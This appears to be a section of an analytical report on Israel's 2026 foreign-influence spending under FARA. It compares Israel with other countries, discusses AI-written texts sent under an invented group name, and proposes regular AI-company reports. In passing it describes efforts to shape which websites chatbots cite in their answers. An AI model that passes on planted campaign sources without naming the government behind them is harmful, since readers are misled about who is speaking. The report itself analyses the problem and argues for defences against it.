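Nick Cleveland-Stout's statement that Israel is on course to be the largest spender in 2026 applies only to spending disclosed under FARA. Ranking first would be new for Israel. Everything-PR (2026), using data from the research group OpenSecrets, ranks Israel tenth for 2016 to 2025, with $214.6 million, just behind Qatar, with $269.3 million. The Washington Examiner's *Foreigners spend billions to influence US politics* reports that Japan led in 2024 with $48.5 million, and that Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea also outspent Israel that year.

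Parscale's contract alone could bring Israel close to the top. It provides about $37.5 million for 2026, or 77 percent of Japan's total in 2024. The Quincy Institute expects Israel's FARA spending to more than triple between 2024 and 2026, but it doesn't give 2026 figures for other countries.

A rough check against the OpenSecrets totals suggests that Cleveland-Stout's forecast is plausible but not certain. Israel's agents spent $185 million from 2016 to 2023, which leaves about $30 million for 2024 and 2025 together, or $15 million a year. Three times that is $45 million, slightly less than Japan spent in 2024 and about half of China's $85.4 million in 2023. Whether the forecast proves correct depends on how much more than triple Israel's spending turns out to be, and on what Japan, China and others spend in 2026.

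The ranking also doesn't measure influence on public opinion, although The Jerusalem Post's paraphrase suggests it does. FARA totals include many kinds of work. The largest part of Japan's total came from an organization that promotes trade and investment, and Israel's includes the everyday operations of the World Zionist Organization. The totals omit covert campaigns, donations to think tanks and the work of American groups such as AIPAC. Israel's lead might be clearer if the ranking counted only campaigns aimed at the public, because most of Parscale's money goes to texts, advertising and media.

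The Jerusalem Post followed Cleveland-Stout's statement with a claim that Qatar had spent around $400 billion to influence American opinion. The figure is an estimate by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a pro-Israel think tank, of Qatar's whole footprint in the United States, including investments. A Qatari stake in an American business may bring political influence, but it isn't comparable to a publicity budget.

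### What is unusual about Israel's campaign

Clock Tower X differs from the other campaigns here because it registered but also used invented names. The Russian, Iranian and Chinese operators hid their identities from everyone. A registered lobbyist who meets a member of Congress normally gives a real name, and the member can look up the client, but Jessica in Alabama had only the names "John" and "Friends for Peace" to look up.

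Registration may also have protected the campaign from removal by Meta. Meta says it removes networks of accounts, foreign or domestic, because their operators use false identities to mislead people, regardless of what they post. Clock Tower X can point to the labels on its websites and YouTube channel, and the text messages went over phone networks, which Meta does not control.

Allies commonly lobby Washington, as Japan's spending shows, but they less often run mass campaigns to keep the president's own voters on their side. In a 2025 procurement document quoted by the Quincy Institute, Israel's Foreign Ministry called it "vital for Israel" that the America First and MAGA movement adopt a pro-Israel stance. Stoic's earlier campaign had concentrated on Democrats.

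Israel's aim also differs from Russia's. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* says Russian campaigns generally try to deepen divisions and weaken trust in democratic institutions, while Chinese ones have generally promoted a favorable view of the Communist Party. Israel wanted Trump's supporters to agree with it, which is closer to the Chinese approach. But after Trump's deal with Iran, a campaign to keep his voters loyal to Israel could easily look like an attack on his policy.

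### The case that this is ordinary public diplomacy

Governments have long bought advertisements, paid for foreign journalists' trips and hired publicists, and one view is that Israel is doing the same with newer tools. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the facts his firm publishes are "fully aligned with longstanding U.S. policy". Chad Schnitger defended the church geofencing plan to the Quincy Institute as "a very common marketing tool" that every American with a smartphone has experienced. He later dropped the plan, citing security concerns.

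Much of the campaign fits this description. Businesses use geofencing, search optimization and AI texting, and Israel has also advertised openly in Times Square. A law that let companies use these methods but denied them to every foreign government would need a good justification. The usual American compromise is registration, which lets foreign governments make their case as long as the public can find out who is paying.

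Craig Holman of Public Citizen disagrees. He told the Examiner that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity" and that he had never heard of another lobbying interest manipulating search results. That is partly because chatbots are so new, and other governments may soon do the same. The stronger objection is to the text messages. In public diplomacy, a government normally speaks for itself, or at least uses a messenger whose connection to it is easy to discover. Most of the recipients in the published examples heard instead from "Friends for Peace", whose connection to Israel was not easy for them to discover. The same messages would have been ordinary public diplomacy if they had been sent as "Friends of Israel, paid for by the Israeli government", even if AI had written every word.

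### Proposals for regular reports by AI companies

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to report regularly on foreign influence, as social media companies already do. She argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI companies can see activity that platforms and governments may miss. The reports would create a public record, give journalists and researchers leads, and help other companies act.

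The Burke Institute case supports her argument, because Meta found its part of the network after OpenAI shared information. Meta also found some use of generative AI in every covert network in its August 2026 report, so AI companies should often have relevant evidence. OpenAI already publishes cases, but a regular schedule would make it harder for a company to report only the cases that suit it. Meta (2026) lists quarterly reports that became semiannual, which shows that a schedule is workable.

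AI companies' reports on banned accounts would cover only part of a campaign like Israel's. They could identify the model used to write the Friends for Peace texts only if SparkFire used a commercial model and the model's developer judged that the texts broke its rules. They wouldn't show how often chatbots cite Allyvia or Hanover, because a website can influence a chatbot's answer even if its owner has no account with the AI company.

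To show how often chatbots draw on websites from governments' campaigns, companies would have to report on their chatbots' sources as well as their users. They could start with the websites that registered agents have disclosed to the Justice Department and publish how often each one appears in answers, on which subjects, and whether the answer mentions the government behind it. The companies have the necessary records, and the figures would replace the handful of test questions outsiders now rely on.
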